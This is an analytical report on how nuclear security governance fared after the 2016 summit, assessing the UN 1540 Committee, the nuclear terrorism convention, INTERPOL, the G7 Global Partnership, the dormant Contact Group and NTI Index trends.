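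The experts have also devoted only a small part of their effort to nuclear security. They concentrated on countries that had no law or programme at all in an area the resolution covers, and every country that handled nuclear material already had some kind of security system in 2004. This was a sensible use of a small staff, but the countries with the most dangerous material got little attention as a result.

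The summit states had an early chance to change this. In their action plan for the UN, they promised to use the 2016 review of the resolution to improve how countries carried it out. The review ended that December, eight months after the summit, and the Security Council then adopted Resolution 2325. According to Roth and Bunn, the new resolution did not call for any new or stronger work on nuclear security.

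Without a definition of "appropriate effective", nobody could have confirmed that the summit states had met their 2021 target for Resolution 1540's nuclear security obligations, and there is little sign that they met it. In the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba, called full implementation "a long-term task", though he was referring to chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Eight of the 193 UN members had still not submitted a first report on their implementation, 21 years after the Council adopted the resolution.

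Other promises in the plan had equally modest results. Governments able to do so were to give more to the UN's disarmament trust fund, but Roth and Bunn found no public sign of a significant increase. The summit states had also promised to promote the summits' results at the UN, but the secretary-general's wide-ranging 2018 disarmament agenda did not mention nuclear security, nuclear terrorism or Resolution 1540.

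### A long mandate and a dispute over the experts

The Council has at least kept the committee in existence. It extended the committee's mandate in February 2022, at about the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That November it unanimously adopted Resolution 2663, which extended the mandate by ten more years, until 30 November 2032 (United Nations, 2022). The resolution also requires a full review after five years and another before the mandate expires.

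Members continued to disagree about the committee's Group of Experts after the unanimous vote. The experts need the committee's approval for each proposal, which any one member can block. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, reports that the United States complained in May 2022 of "self-defeating constraints" that no other Council body had to accept. Russia wanted the experts to have a more limited role. The Council told the committee to review its guidelines for the experts by 30 April 2023, but Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2024) reports that members still had not agreed on them almost a year after the deadline.

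The dispute has practical effects. In November 2025 the United States said that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings, where they could have met the officials who carry out the resolution. By March 2026 only six of the nine experts were in post, and the committee had no chair because Council members were still dividing up chair posts for the year, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Preparations for the next full review, due by December 2027, had nevertheless begun.

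The committee also continued its routine work, taking part in 26 outreach events in 2025. So far, 157 countries have named an official as their contact for the resolution. In December 2025 the committee helped train contacts from Latin America and the Caribbean in Panama City, in the region's first such course since 2016. In November 2024 it had updated its process for passing countries' requests for help to possible donors, to make it faster. Forty-six countries and 20 organisations have offered assistance, but the committee received only five new requests in 2025. At the same time, Council members said that developing countries had too little access to help. General offers may be of limited use to a ministry that lacks the staff to write a request, or whose request no donor wants to fund.

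Most of this activity does not concern the protection of nuclear material. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, mainly describes meetings on export controls, including a seminar in Tokyo for officials from 29 countries and a course in India for officials from nine. In April 2026 the office helped Costa Rica, which has no nuclear power plants, draft a national plan for implementing the resolution. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions took part, with German funding. For a country with no plutonium to guard, customs law is probably the right place to start. UNODA also reports that competition for donor money is growing.

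The subject of the committee's first technical guide matters more. In Resolution 2663 the Council encouraged the committee to work with the experts to publish voluntary guides to the obligations. A guide to nuclear security could explain what "appropriate effective" means in practice, perhaps by referring to the IAEA's existing recommendations. But the guide that the committee approved in September 2025 deals with export controls.

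### The nuclear terrorism convention

The other main subject of the UN plan was the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which countries finished negotiating at the UN in 2005. It mainly deals with how police and courts handle people who acquire or use nuclear material for terrorism or attack a nuclear facility. Unlike the amended Convention, it also covers radioactive sources used in hospitals and factories, so it matters even to countries without a nuclear industry.

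The summit states had hoped to convene the convention's tenth-anniversary meeting through a resolution of the UN General Assembly. Canada hosted the meeting in Vienna on 5 December 2017, in partnership with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Canada's ambassador and the acting head of a UNODC branch presided. UNODC's *Vienna event marks 10th anniversary of convention to tackle nuclear terrorism* (2017) reports just over 100 participants from 47 delegations. The convention had 112 parties at the time, and countries that had only signed it could also attend, so most of the parties were absent.

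The IAEA's *Resumen de los Copresidentes del evento celebrado con motivo del 10º aniversario* (2018), the co-chairs' summary, suggests that the discussion was useful at a technical level. Canada explained how it had combined 38 criminalization requirements from the two treaties into four broad offences. Canadian and Slovak officials reported on an exercise they had held that January, in which participants noticed that neither treaty defines when a threat is "credible". That could matter if one government wanted to invoke the treaty and another thought the threat was imaginary. A panel then worked through hypothetical cases in which suspects and accomplices were in different countries, some of them not parties to the convention. The co-chairs recommended that parties tell the UN which national authority others should contact, as the convention already requires. They did not agree on another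 meeting of the parties, and suggested using the 2021 review of the amended Convention to promote this convention.

Membership has grown since 2016, but at a much slower rate.

| Date | Parties | Average number joining each year since the previous date |
|---|---:|---:|
| April 2016 | 104 | about 10 (since the convention opened in September 2005) |
| December 2017 | 112 | about 5 |
| Early 2020 | 116 | about 2 |
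| March 2024 | 124 | about 2 |
| May 2026 | 127 | 1 to 2 |

The figures for 2016 and 2020 come from Roth and Bunn, the 2024 figure from UNODC (2024), and the latest from the list in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*. As with the amended Convention, the most willing countries had joined first.

UN Geneva's *Nuclear terror threat ‘has never been so high’* (2026) reports that some 66 countries remain outside. Mauro Miedico, who heads the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre and helped to lead the 2017 meeting, told UN Geneva that they lack technical capacity rather than political will. This is plausible for many small countries, whose parliaments have other priorities and few lawyers who know the subject. Helping them is fairly cheap. Global Affairs Canada's *Engaging parliamentarians in promoting nuclear security legal frameworks*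 (2025) describes a grant of about C$316,000 that pays for meetings of parliamentarians in Africa, the Pacific and the Caribbean. But Pakistan, Israel and Iran are not parties either, and all three have the expertise to draft a criminal law, so their reasons are presumably political.

### INTERPOL's plan and how its staff used it

INTERPOL's staff had more influence over their plan than the UN's experts had over the resolution's priorities. In early 2016 INTERPOL and the United States announced that ideas from countries at a joint conference would feed into the plan. Roth and Bunn report that the drafters drew closely on what INTERPOL already hoped to do. INTERPOL's staff then used the plan as a road map and, when proposing new work, as evidence of support from national leaders. Because the plan reflected INTERPOL's existing aims, its staff wanted to carry it out, but it also contained few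 demands they would have found unwelcome.

The Nuclear Security Summit's plan for INTERPOL covers information, support for investigations, training, and money and staff. The work on investigations includes Operation Fail Safe, under which INTERPOL helps countries to keep track of known nuclear smugglers:

1. Analysts collect information on past cases in a database called Project Geiger.
2. INTERPOL issues a "Green Notice", a warning about a person whose criminal record suggests a possible danger to the public.
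3. When police or border officers in a member country check that person's name, they see the warning and can decide whether to investigate.

INTERPOL's *Effective information sharing underpins efforts against nuclear terrorism*, published in 2016, reports that the organisation had issued notices for 11 people convicted over HEU smuggling in Georgia and Moldova between 2003 and 2011. The number is small, but confirmed HEU cases are also rare, and someone who has already found a supplier or buyer is worth watching.

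By the end of 2019, INTERPOL had made progress in all four parts of the plan. It had improved how Project Geiger gathers and analyses public reports of incidents, and had run courses and exercises for police, customs officers, health workers and regulators. Project Stone gave Caribbean countries training and technical support to detect and intercept smuggled nuclear material. INTERPOL also planned to go back and assess whether its training from years earlier had worked, which most nuclear security programmes do not do.

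Two of the plan's more specific products were still unfinished. The summit states had wanted a study of scams and hoaxes, in which swindlers offer material that turns out to be harmless or does not exist. These offers take up specialist teams' time, and the study was meant to help police respond in proportion. Partner countries were reviewing a draft in early 2020. INTERPOL began an online course on nuclear security but did not complete it, because some of the countries it wanted to reach, probably those that needed the course most, could not support online training.

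Funding was the programme's main weakness. INTERPOL's main donors are the United States, Canada and Britain, and Roth and Bunn found that the funding sources for its nuclear work had barely changed since the summits. In 2016, the year the summit states promised additional funding, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation cut its contribution, which put the wider programme on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats at risk. Funding was reportedly adequate again by the end of 2019. INTERPOL did not publish a separate budget for its nuclear work, so outsiders could not check whether it received the promised increase.

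INTERPOL had about 30 people working on radiological and nuclear crime in 2017, including administrative staff. A team that small is vulnerable if one donor cuts funding, and the largest potential cut would now come from the United States. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, describes American budgets for international nuclear security work as in a "nosedive" across several agencies, but does not say how much this affects INTERPOL.

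Even a well-funded INTERPOL would not address most of the summits' agenda. Its nuclear programme deals mainly with material already lost or stolen, and the police it trains do not decide how many guards a reactor needs.

### How the Global Partnership matches donors with requests

The Global Partnership can pay for guards' equipment, fences and training, though only in countries that want the help. It works as a regular meeting place between countries with needs and governments with money. Its members and the organisations that carry out projects meet twice a year under whichever country holds the G7 presidency. According to the Global Partnership's *How we work*, four expert subgroups handle the details. A typical project goes through these steps:

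1. Members compare information on threats and agree on priorities.
2. A country or organisation that needs support writes a proposal and circulates it before a meeting.
3. Its officials present the proposal to possible donors, usually in the subgroup for that subject.
4. A donor that likes the proposal funds it, alone or with others.
5. Members report their projects in an annual list, partly so that two donors do not pay for the same thing.

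*MoD initiates international projects to enhance nuclear and radiological security*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives an example of the third step. A Ukrainian colonel presented the ministry's proposals, including better protection for sites with dangerous radioactive material, to the nuclear and radiological subgroup in Chișinău, Moldova. Canada's foreign ministry organised the session.

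The method is quick because nobody has to persuade the whole membership. But donors choose what interests them, so an urgent but unattractive request may go unfunded. In the Nuclear Security Summit's plan for the partnership, members aimed to reduce this risk by considering requests that countries had sent to the 1540 Committee and needs that the IAEA had identified in its national plans, in addition to holding the yearly matchmaking event.

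### The projects and the promises left over

After 2016 the nuclear subgroup carried out many projects in the plan's priority areas, such as insider threats, transport and computer security. Roth and Bunn put the planned spending at tens of millions of dollars. The United States usually paid for the largest projects, while the biggest from other members tended to cost $1 million to $2 million. Global Affairs Canada's *Cybersecurity Resilience in Nuclear Security* (2026), a grant made that March, is an example of what such a sum buys, although the public register does not link it to the partnership. It provides almost C$1.5 million over two and a half years to assess nuclear facilities' cyber defences in Ukraine and three other regions, teach online courses, simulate attacks and recommend policies.

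The Global Partnership's *GP Annex* gives much larger figures for the partnership as a whole, because they also include chemical and biological projects.

| Year | Projects | Value (US$) | Members reporting projects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 295 | 1.1 billion | 18 |
| 2019 | 182 | 534 million | not stated |
| 2020 | 245 | 669 million | 14 |
| 2021 | 181 | 477 million | 10 |
| 2022 | 282 | 2.1 billion | 17 |
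| 2023 | 319 | 2.0 billion | 25 |
| 2024 | 424 | 1.9 billion | 18 |
| 2025 | 344 | 3.1 billion | 15 |

The totals are a rough guide at best, because the number of members reporting changes so much from year to year. Even so, the partnership was clearly not winding down, since fewer members reported in 2025 than in 2018 but the total value they reported was nearly three times as high.

Holgate wrote in June 2025 that the partnership's focus had shifted to chemical and biological threats. But Davenport (2026), in *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*, reports that nearly half of the 344 projects for 2025 dealt with nuclear and radiological security, compared with just over 100 on biological threats and 56 on chemical ones. These counts don't show how much money each subject received, and Holgate may have meant political attention. At the end of its 2025 presidency, Canada highlighted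 as achievements a strategy on technologies such as artificial intelligence and gene editing, new aims for biosecurity and a revised approach to chemical security. Nuclear work seems to have remained the largest part of the partnership's routine activity but to have stopped being its top priority.

Members kept some of their promises about how the partnership should operate. The nuclear subgroup adopted a fuller format for reporting each project's purpose, funding and progress, and the partnership publishes its annual lists. But Roth and Bunn found by 2020 that three other ideas had gone nowhere:

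- Members had not created a way to release money quickly in an emergency.
- They had not expanded the group. NTI's *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction*, a history that runs to 2018, lists 30 members, and Davenport counts 31 in 2026.
- They had not drawn the G7 leaders further into the work.

The last failure is the most surprising. The partnership belongs to the G7, whose leaders meet every year, so it had easier access to heads of government than the other four bodies. France's plans for its presidency, which the Global Partnership (2026) published in January, again include finding new members and making the work better known, ten years after members promised to seek both.

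By 2020 the Global Partnership was the only one of the five bodies to have discussed updating its action plan, though the discussions led to no update. In 2025 it updated its general guidelines and hired Chatham House, a London research institute, for its first independent evaluation. According to the partnership's summary, the evaluators looked at 13 projects or groups of projects and at how the members work together. They concluded that the partnership had played a decisive part in reducing the dangers it was founded to address, and that its disappearance would leave a dangerous gap.

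The evaluators were more critical of the members. Some do not attend meetings regularly, and the partnership depends on a few funders and committed individuals. Priorities can also lose momentum when the presidency moves to another country each year. They made 17 recommendations, and the members have promised a joint reply. Because the partnership commissioned the study, the criticism is more credible than the praise.

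### Russia's removal and the work in Ukraine

In 2011 Russia promised $2 billion towards the partnership's second decade. On 24 March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the other G8 leaders expelled it from the group. They took the decision in The Hague, where they had gathered for the third Nuclear Security Summit.

Russia's expulsion is only part of the reason the partnership's members now do very little work there. Russia also broke with the United States over nuclear security that year and would probably have become a difficult host for foreign projects anyway. Roth and Bunn believe that Russia's absence reduces the partnership's ability to play a central role in nuclear security. The partnership had already begun to work worldwide in 2011, so it still had work to do when its original purpose disappeared.

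Russia's absence made it easier to help Ukraine. By 2018 donors had a system for sharing information about their projects there, to learn from each other and avoid overlaps. They developed the idea in the partnership's meetings, though the system was not officially part of the partnership. After the full-scale invasion in 2022, no member had an interest in blocking assistance to Ukraine. Davenport reports that members have since paid to improve the protection of Ukrainian nuclear facilities and to train police to counter nuclear smuggling. The war may explain part of the rise in the value of the partnership's reported projects, from $477 million in 2021 to $2.1 billion in 2022, although seven more members reported that year.

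Donors can supply equipment and training to sites that Ukraine controls, but they cannot protect the Zaporizhzhia plant from the army occupying it. Concentrating on Ukraine also probably strengthens the partnership's image as a Western club, which the Chatham House evaluation listed among its problems. That image may make it harder for France to recruit members from other regions.

### Why none of them took over the summits' role

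Technical work continued in all three bodies because it needs few people to agree. A course for customs officers, for example, needs a donor, a host and some instructors. Much of the work had also begun before the plans and would have continued without them. Roth and Bunn credit INTERPOL with a modest contribution and think the Global Partnership clearly helped nuclear security. They are more doubtful about the UN because they found that Resolution 1540 had changed very little at nuclear sites.

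Deciding what governments should do next is harder, and each body lacked something it would have needed:

| Body | What it could offer | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Legal authority over every member, including over military material | A single committee member can block the experts' proposals, and the United States and Russia disagree about the experts' role |
| INTERPOL | Direct links between national police forces | Its nuclear programme begins mostly after material has gone missing |
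| Global Partnership | Money and a connection to the G7 leaders | Members discuss projects in other countries more than security in their own, and Russia is absent |

The UN had the strongest claim to take over from the summits. Resolution 1540 binds all member states because the Security Council adopted it, but that also made it hard to build on, since the Council's permanent members can veto anything stronger. The Global Partnership was more agile because it was small and voluntary, but this meant it could not represent most of the countries that hold nuclear material. The summits had avoided the choice between universal authority and agility for a few years by inviting only selected countries and using gift baskets, which were joint pledges by groups of willing states.

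These obstacles might have mattered less if the summit states had tried to overcome them. Roth and Bunn observe that the plans could have included regular national pledges and progress reports but did not. Neither the UN nor the Global Partnership tried to become a place where governments negotiated new commitments, and the plans gave them no reason to. It is therefore unfair to say that they failed at a task no one had clearly given them.

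To repair this, Roth and Bunn suggested in 2020 that outside experts assess the nuclear security work of each of the five bodies. Each body would then write its own new five-year plan, with measurable goals and dates, and all five would compare drafts at a joint meeting. Plans written by the bodies themselves would also have avoided the resentment that the summits' guest list had caused. The Chatham House study comes closest to the outside assessment they suggested, but it examined the Global Partnership's work on all weapons of mass destruction, not just nuclear security, and was published a decade after the plan it might have helped to replace.

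## The Nuclear Security Contact Group

The Nuclear Security Contact Group was the only new body to come out of the 2016 summit. Its founders wanted to keep the sherpas and their deputies working together after the leaders stopped meeting. The White House called these officials a "tight-knit community of action" (quoted in Tobey, 2016, *Descending From the Summit*) and promised that they would keep meeting regularly to coordinate how governments carried out their commitments.

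In September 2016, two months before Donald Trump won the presidential election, the former American nuclear security official William Tobey wrote that the group might become one of the summits' most important lasting results. Officials do most of the work of any summit out of public view, preparing the agenda and following up the decisions, and he hoped the group could continue that work without the leaders. He also expected it to find gaps and overlaps between the five action plans, since none of the five bodies could oversee the others. But he warned that it would need sustained, high-level attention from American diplomats under the next president.

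### The founding text

Thirty-nine governments, INTERPOL and the United Nations announced the group on the last day of the summit, in the Obama administration's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016). Israel had joined by October, when Canada, the group's first convener, sent the IAEA a slightly revised version of the statement. The IAEA made it available to all its members as INFCIRC/899, *Communication dated 24 October 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016). Any country that accepted the principles could now join by writing to the convener.

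The members took on five tasks:

- to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference, and at other related meetings if that was useful
- to discuss nuclear security broadly, including new trends that needed more attention
- to "promote and assess" how governments carried out their commitments
- to stay in contact with independent experts and the nuclear industry
- to decide on any further steps

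They could also recommend future summits to their leaders.

Assessing the commitments was by far the largest task. It covered the four communiqués, the 2010 work plan, the five action plans, the gift baskets and every national pledge. The action plans alone contained 137 items, and many of the national pledges appeared only in governments' own reports.

The Contact Group had the job of assessing the commitments made at the summits, but its founding text did not provide the means to do so. The group had no secretariat to keep a list of the commitments and no budget to hire one. Members promised to appoint a senior official but not to keep filing the progress reports they had written for the summits, so the group had less information than the summits did.

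The text also contains nothing about how to choose a convener, how long one should serve or what the job involves. The word "convener" appears only in Canada's covering note. This omission kept the arrangement flexible and probably seemed unimportant while a willing government held the post. It also meant that no other government had a duty to step in if a convener stopped calling meetings.

The yearly meeting gave officials a regular date, but without the pressure that a leader's attendance creates. Anne Harrington, a senior official in the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and materials, told Tobey that preparing a president or prime minister for a summit had meant briefing everyone below them as well, because a minister could not know less than the leader. Officials preparing to meet other officials had less reason to involve their ministers.

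Still, an informal group had some chance of working. Tobey points out that a country that improves its nuclear security becomes somewhat safer even if others do nothing, whereas one that disarms or cuts carbon emissions alone might put itself at a disadvantage. The members could therefore manage without penalties or inspectors, provided enough of them kept asking one another what they had done.

### Who joined and who stayed out

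The 40 founding governments made up about three-quarters of the 53 that had attended at least one summit. They included six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Britain, France, China, India and Israel. The IAEA's page for INFCIRC/899 lists eight later additions.

| Date the IAEA published the letter | Country | Summit participant? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Philippines | Yes |
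| March 2017 | Luxembourg | No |
| April 2017 | Colombia | No |
| May 2017 | Slovenia | No |
| March 2018 | Malaysia | Yes |
| 5 July 2018 | Not named in the list | – |
| 13 July 2018 | Qatar | No |
| April 2019 | Pakistan | Yes |

At least four of the eight had never attended a summit, so opening the group had some effect on the resentment over the guest list. But four is a small number compared with the well over a hundred IAEA members that had never received an invitation. Malaysia's letter shows how membership could lead to more specific commitments, because Malaysia used it to join the group and seven of the former gift baskets at once. Pakistan's decision to join was probably the most valuable, since it brought a seventh nuclear-armed state into a group that already included India.

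North Korea and Russia were the only nuclear-armed states outside the group. North Korea had never taken part in the summits, and Russia holds more weapons-usable material than any other country. South Africa, which has hundreds of kilograms of HEU left from its abandoned weapons programme, had attended the summits but is not on the list of members. Algeria, Azerbaijan, Brazil, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey also took part in the summits and are not listed, although one of them could be the country that joined in early July 2018.

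The IAEA was not a founding member, even though INTERPOL and the UN joined and the group planned to meet alongside the agency's own conference. The founding text doesn't explain why. Giving the agency a seat might have annoyed IAEA members who had not been invited to the summits.

The group included China and India as well as Western donors. Both countries support the G77's statements at the IAEA, so the group could in principle have settled some disagreements before they reached the agency's conference. Their membership also made the group less likely to take a strong common position against the G77.

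### The American lead moves to the State Department

Hungary took over as convener in September 2018, according to *Statement of Hungary* (Molnár, 2019), a speech by the Hungarian ambassador responsible for arms control. The best public record of a Contact Group meeting is *Nuclear Security Challenges and Opportunities* (Ford, 2018), a speech that Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, gave to the members in Vienna on 20 September that year. Ford congratulated the new convener and said this was the first meeting since the American lead on the issue had moved from the National Security Council staff to the State Department.

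The National Security Council staff work for the president and coordinate the departments involved in foreign and security policy. The summits had depended on officials with similar access to their own leaders. The State Department runs American diplomacy, but the Department of Energy manages much of the practical work on nuclear material abroad, and an assistant secretary of state cannot give it orders. Other governments also had less reason to send someone close to their leader when the American representative came from the State Department.

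The change mainly lowered the rank of American representation in the group. Ford, the new American representative, had worked on nuclear security at the White House before moving to the State Department, so he knew the subject well. He also assured the members that nuclear security remained a high priority for the Trump administration. But Tobey had said that the group's success depended on high-level American attention, and two years later the White House no longer directly led the work.

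Ford said in the speech that the summits had been the "promise-making" phase and that governments now had to make "promise-keeping" a routine. He meant that partners should make sure everyone followed through on their commitments, and that good security should become normal practice for governments and companies. At the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, he later compared the summit pledges to New Year's resolutions that send people to the gym for a few weeks. Ford's *Nuclear Security: Rededication and Refocus* (2019) calls for something closer to a long-term fitness programme.

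The aim was reasonable, given how many pledges governments had made in six years. Much of the remaining work, such as training guards and testing defences against insiders, is continuous and better handled as routine work than at ceremonial events. But governments had announced new promises at the same summits where they accounted for their old ones, and Ford separated the two. In Vienna he proposed no common reporting form, timetable or public list of unfinished commitments to replace this arrangement. Members told each other about their countries' activities at the meeting, which Ford found helpful, but a government describing its own work can easily leave out a promise it has not kept.

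The IAEA's nuclear security division received about 85 percent of its operating budget from voluntary contributions, and the United States had supplied about a third of those contributions in 2016 and 2017. Ford told the group that this reliance made the division's income unpredictable and that more should come from regular funding. Many of the group's members could argue for the change on the agency's board.

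### What the meetings produced

According to Ford, by December 2019 the group had a website, a joint paper and some influence at the IAEA. He told an audience at the Stimson Center that the agency had gradually increased its regular budget for nuclear security over the previous two years, and he credited much of the increase to the Contact Group and other like-minded governments.

The claim is plausible, since a group of diplomats can be good at persuading IAEA members to support a budget increase. But the increase did not make up for the funding that the agency's nuclear security work was losing elsewhere, and the division's total spending fell over roughly the same period. Ford also had an interest in showing that the group produced results, because his department now represented the United States in it.

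The joint paper, called "Our Collective Commitment", was the group's main written product. According to Ford, it urged governments to:

- join the amended Convention and the nuclear terrorism convention, and carry out Resolution 1540
- adopt adequate national laws and help other countries to do the same
- improve protection against insiders and cyber attacks, and the security of radioactive sources
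- support the IAEA's work with steadier budgets and a wider range of donors

Most of this was already in the action plans. The paper was more original in how it argued for nuclear security. It described good security as "a crucial enabler" of sharing nuclear technology, because countries would be reluctant to supply reactors or radioactive material that thieves could easily reach. This directly addressed the fear among developing countries that security rules would restrict their access to technology. The members also discussed how to use this argument in their national statements.

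Ford welcomed the fact that members had not negotiated the paper line by line. He called it informal "food for thought" and contrasted it with the weak compromises that large meetings often produce. Skipping the negotiation allowed the paper to be clearer, but governments could agree with its general argument without accepting any particular duty. The gift baskets had also avoided weak compromises, but they had signatories whom others could hold to a promise. American officials had played a key part in preparing the paper, which suggests the group still relied on the country that had organised the summits.

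Ford acknowledged that progress had been slower than he had hoped, even among the group's own members. He thought some members treated attendance as proof of commitment and did too little afterwards. He also said the members had made limited headway against political hostility to nuclear security in some countries. This criticism deserves more weight than his claim about the budget because he was an official trying to promote the group.

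To get members to do more, the United States asked them what the main obstacles to better nuclear security were, how the group and the IAEA could help overcome them, and what specific results governments might achieve in the next few years. The last question came close to restoring the summits' practice of having governments arrive with something to announce. Ford did not report any answers, and the group had little time left to act on them.

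Ford distinguished governments that were unable to improve their security from those that were unwilling. A government might not know what good practice involved, might lack money or skills, or might be too busy with another crisis. Training and equipment could help with the first two problems. Governments that considered security too expensive or a Western imposition were harder to help. Ford called the latter view "simply silly", which was unlikely to persuade anyone who held it. The group's argument about access to technology was more useful because it addressed something those governments wanted.

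### The proposal for deputy ministers

In early 2020, Roth and Bunn described the group as "perhaps the most functional and focused" forum still available for governments to discuss the next steps in nuclear security. Its membership had grown slightly and it had continued to hold regular discussions. But they thought the group had failed to give new initiatives much momentum or political support, and they could not tell whether the talks had changed any government's decisions.

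These judgments are compatible because the group had little competition from the five bodies with action plans. It at least brought officials together to talk about nuclear security as a whole, which made it a good place to discuss decisions that someone with more authority still had to make.

Roth and Bunn blamed the slow pace on the loss of the summits' deadlines and of officials' access to the highest levels of government. They suggested that deputy ministers attend the group's meetings about once a year. A deputy minister can often move money within a ministry or order a reluctant agency to act, and is much easier to bring to Vienna than a president. This would not have required a new treaty or a change to the group's founding text, which already let members choose how senior their representatives should be.

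The proposal would have solved only part of the problem. Without an obligation to bring results, deputy ministers could have simply given more speeches, as ministers had at the IAEA in 2016. Their staffs would also have needed to gather pledges in advance and check whether the previous year's had been kept. A deputy minister for energy usually cannot decide matters that belong to the interior or defence ministry. Even so, a few interested governments could easily have tried the idea at one meeting.

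### The meeting planned for 2020 and the years after it

Members had kept Hungary in the post beyond its first year. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary plays key role in boosting nuclear security, says foreign minister* reports that Péter Szijjártó told the IAEA's General Conference that Hungary had been asked to preside for another year, which he presented as recognition of its leading role. The article calls the body the "Nuclear Security Working Group", a small sign that it received little public attention.

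Ambassador György Molnár described the group's plans at a UN seminar in New York on 2–3 March 2020. According to the Permanent Mission of Hungary to the UN (2020), the group planned to meet next in Hungary that June. Members would decide on its next tasks in light of the IAEA's February ministerial conference and discuss new technological challenges, including cyber attacks and artificial intelligence. A separate meeting in a member's own country, with the group's future on the agenda, could have been a good opportunity to consider Roth and Bunn's proposal.

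The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March, and the June meeting probably never took place, at least as planned. Neakrase writes that the group became dormant during the pandemic, after struggling to keep senior officials consistently involved.

The group had shown signs of weakness before then. In *Reviving political momentum to strengthen global nuclear security*, an October 2019 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Neakrase looks for ways to regain leaders' attention. She recommends the 2020 ministerial conference, the first review conference of the amended Convention and regional meetings, but not the Contact Group. However, NTI, where she worked, listed a meeting of the group among the important events ahead in its report on a discussion with officials the following month.

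The pandemic explains why the Contact Group stopped meeting, but not why it never resumed. The amended Convention's review conference was about a year late, but it took place because the treaty required the IAEA's director general to convene it. The Global Partnership continued because the G7 presidency, which passes to a different country each year, includes the job of running it. No one had a comparable duty to reconvene the Contact Group. Its founding text named the IAEA's General Conference as the occasion for its meetings, and that conference still took place every September, with many of the members' diplomats already there.

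The break between Russia and the West also does not fully explain the group's long inactivity. The Global Initiative could not work without Russia, one of its chairs, but Russia had never joined the Contact Group. The war may have made a meeting that included China and India more awkward, but the group had already been inactive for some time by 2022.

In June 2025 Holgate called the Contact Group "moribund". She also drew up a calendar of events at which supporters of nuclear security could seek attention or new commitments. For 2025 and 2026 it lists the IAEA's General Conference, several treaty anniversaries and a non-proliferation conference in Moscow, but no meeting of the Contact Group. She still found the group's website useful as a record of which countries had joined the former gift baskets.

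Neither Holgate nor Neakrase describes any attempt to revive the group. When the United States looked for a new forum in 2024, it created the Global Forum to replace the Global Initiative's work on smuggling and emergency response. Neakrase's proposals of early 2026 include informal working groups and coalitions of interested governments, which the Contact Group could easily have organised. But she concentrates on the conferences due in 2027 and 2028, which have firm dates and IAEA staff to run them.

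The members seem never to have used their right to recommend another summit. None of these accounts mentions such a recommendation, and no summit has taken place since 2016. Ford wanted nuclear security to become routine enough to need no special event, and Neakrase wrote in 2019 that leaders did not have to hold regular summits as long as they treated the subject as a priority. The right added little, because officials could already advise their own leaders to hold a summit, and one could happen only if a leader was willing to host it.

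## Whether progress on nuclear security continued after the summits

With the Contact Group dormant, no group of governments checks whether countries kept their summit commitments. Most of what outsiders know about progress since 2016 comes from the NTI Index, which NTI has published since 2012 with a research company in the Economist group. Scores rose until about 2018 and then nearly levelled off. By 2023 they were falling in the countries that hold weapons-usable material.

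### How NTI scores countries

The fifth edition of NTI's Nuclear Security Index, *Losing Focus in a Disordered World* (2020), contains three rankings. The theft ranking covers the 22 countries that hold at least one kilogram of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Another ranking rates how well 153 countries and Taiwan, which hold less than that or none, support international efforts. The sabotage ranking covers 46 countries and Taiwan, which have reactors or other facilities where an attack could release radiation.

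The researchers use published laws, official reports, news coverage and interviews with experts, as NTI explains on its website. They give each country 0 to 100 points in up to five categories:

- how much material it holds and at how many sites, where less earns more points
- the security measures its rules require, such as guards, staff vetting and protection against cyber attacks
- its support for treaties and voluntary initiatives
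- its laws for carrying out those commitments, and whether its regulator is independent
- its risk environment, which includes political stability, corruption and terrorism

The overall score is a weighted average, and an international panel of experts advises on the weights. Countries can reach similar totals in different ways. In 2020 Britain had the highest score of the 22 countries for security measures (96), the lowest for quantities and sites (14), and 76 overall. Norway scored 47 for security measures but 82 overall, partly because it has little nuclear material and a stable government.

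NTI does not visit sites. Its scores mostly describe rules on paper, so a country can score well even if its guards are poorly trained, and can lose points by keeping good rules secret. Governments may comment on the data before publication, but NTI (2016) reports that only 25 of the 47 governments concerned reviewed it for that year's edition. NTI also changes its questions. In 2020 it made some harder and added others on security culture, meaning whether staff take security seriously. The changes that NTI calculates within a single edition are therefore a better guide to progress than totals from different years.

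The Index partly measures how far countries have carried out the summits' own agenda. A country earns points for joining the information circulars, publishing the findings of an IAEA review or sending a minister to the agency's conference. The Index does not cover smuggling, the main concern of the Global Initiative and INTERPOL.

NTI has also campaigned for leaders to stay involved in nuclear security, so it is not a neutral observer. Holgate and Neakrase, who have both published judgments of the handover, led the expert panel's discussions for the Index's 2020 edition, so their agreement with the Index does not independently confirm it.

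### The scores from 2016 to 2026

Progress began to slow before the summits ended. In January 2016, two and a half months before the last summit, NTI found no improvement since 2014 in protecting sites, accounting for material, guarding against insiders, securing transport or responding to an attack. Nearly half the countries it assessed had no requirement to protect nuclear facilities from cyber attacks. In the 2020 edition of the assessment, NTI's chief executive, Ernest Moniz, wrote that the results showed a significant slowdown "for the first time", which is inconsistent with what NTI announced in 2016.

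Progress then picked up again. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which helps fund the Index, 78 percent of the countries at risk of sabotage had improved their preventive measures by the 2018 edition. NTI's 2020 tables also show improvement. The 45 countries in the sabotage ranking with scores for the whole period gained an average of 5.8 points between 2016 and 2018.

Much of this increase came from governments signing up to treaties and initiatives. The average score for this rose by 10.6 points, compared with only 4.0 for security measures. The amended Convention had just come into force, and summit states were turning their gift baskets into information circulars.

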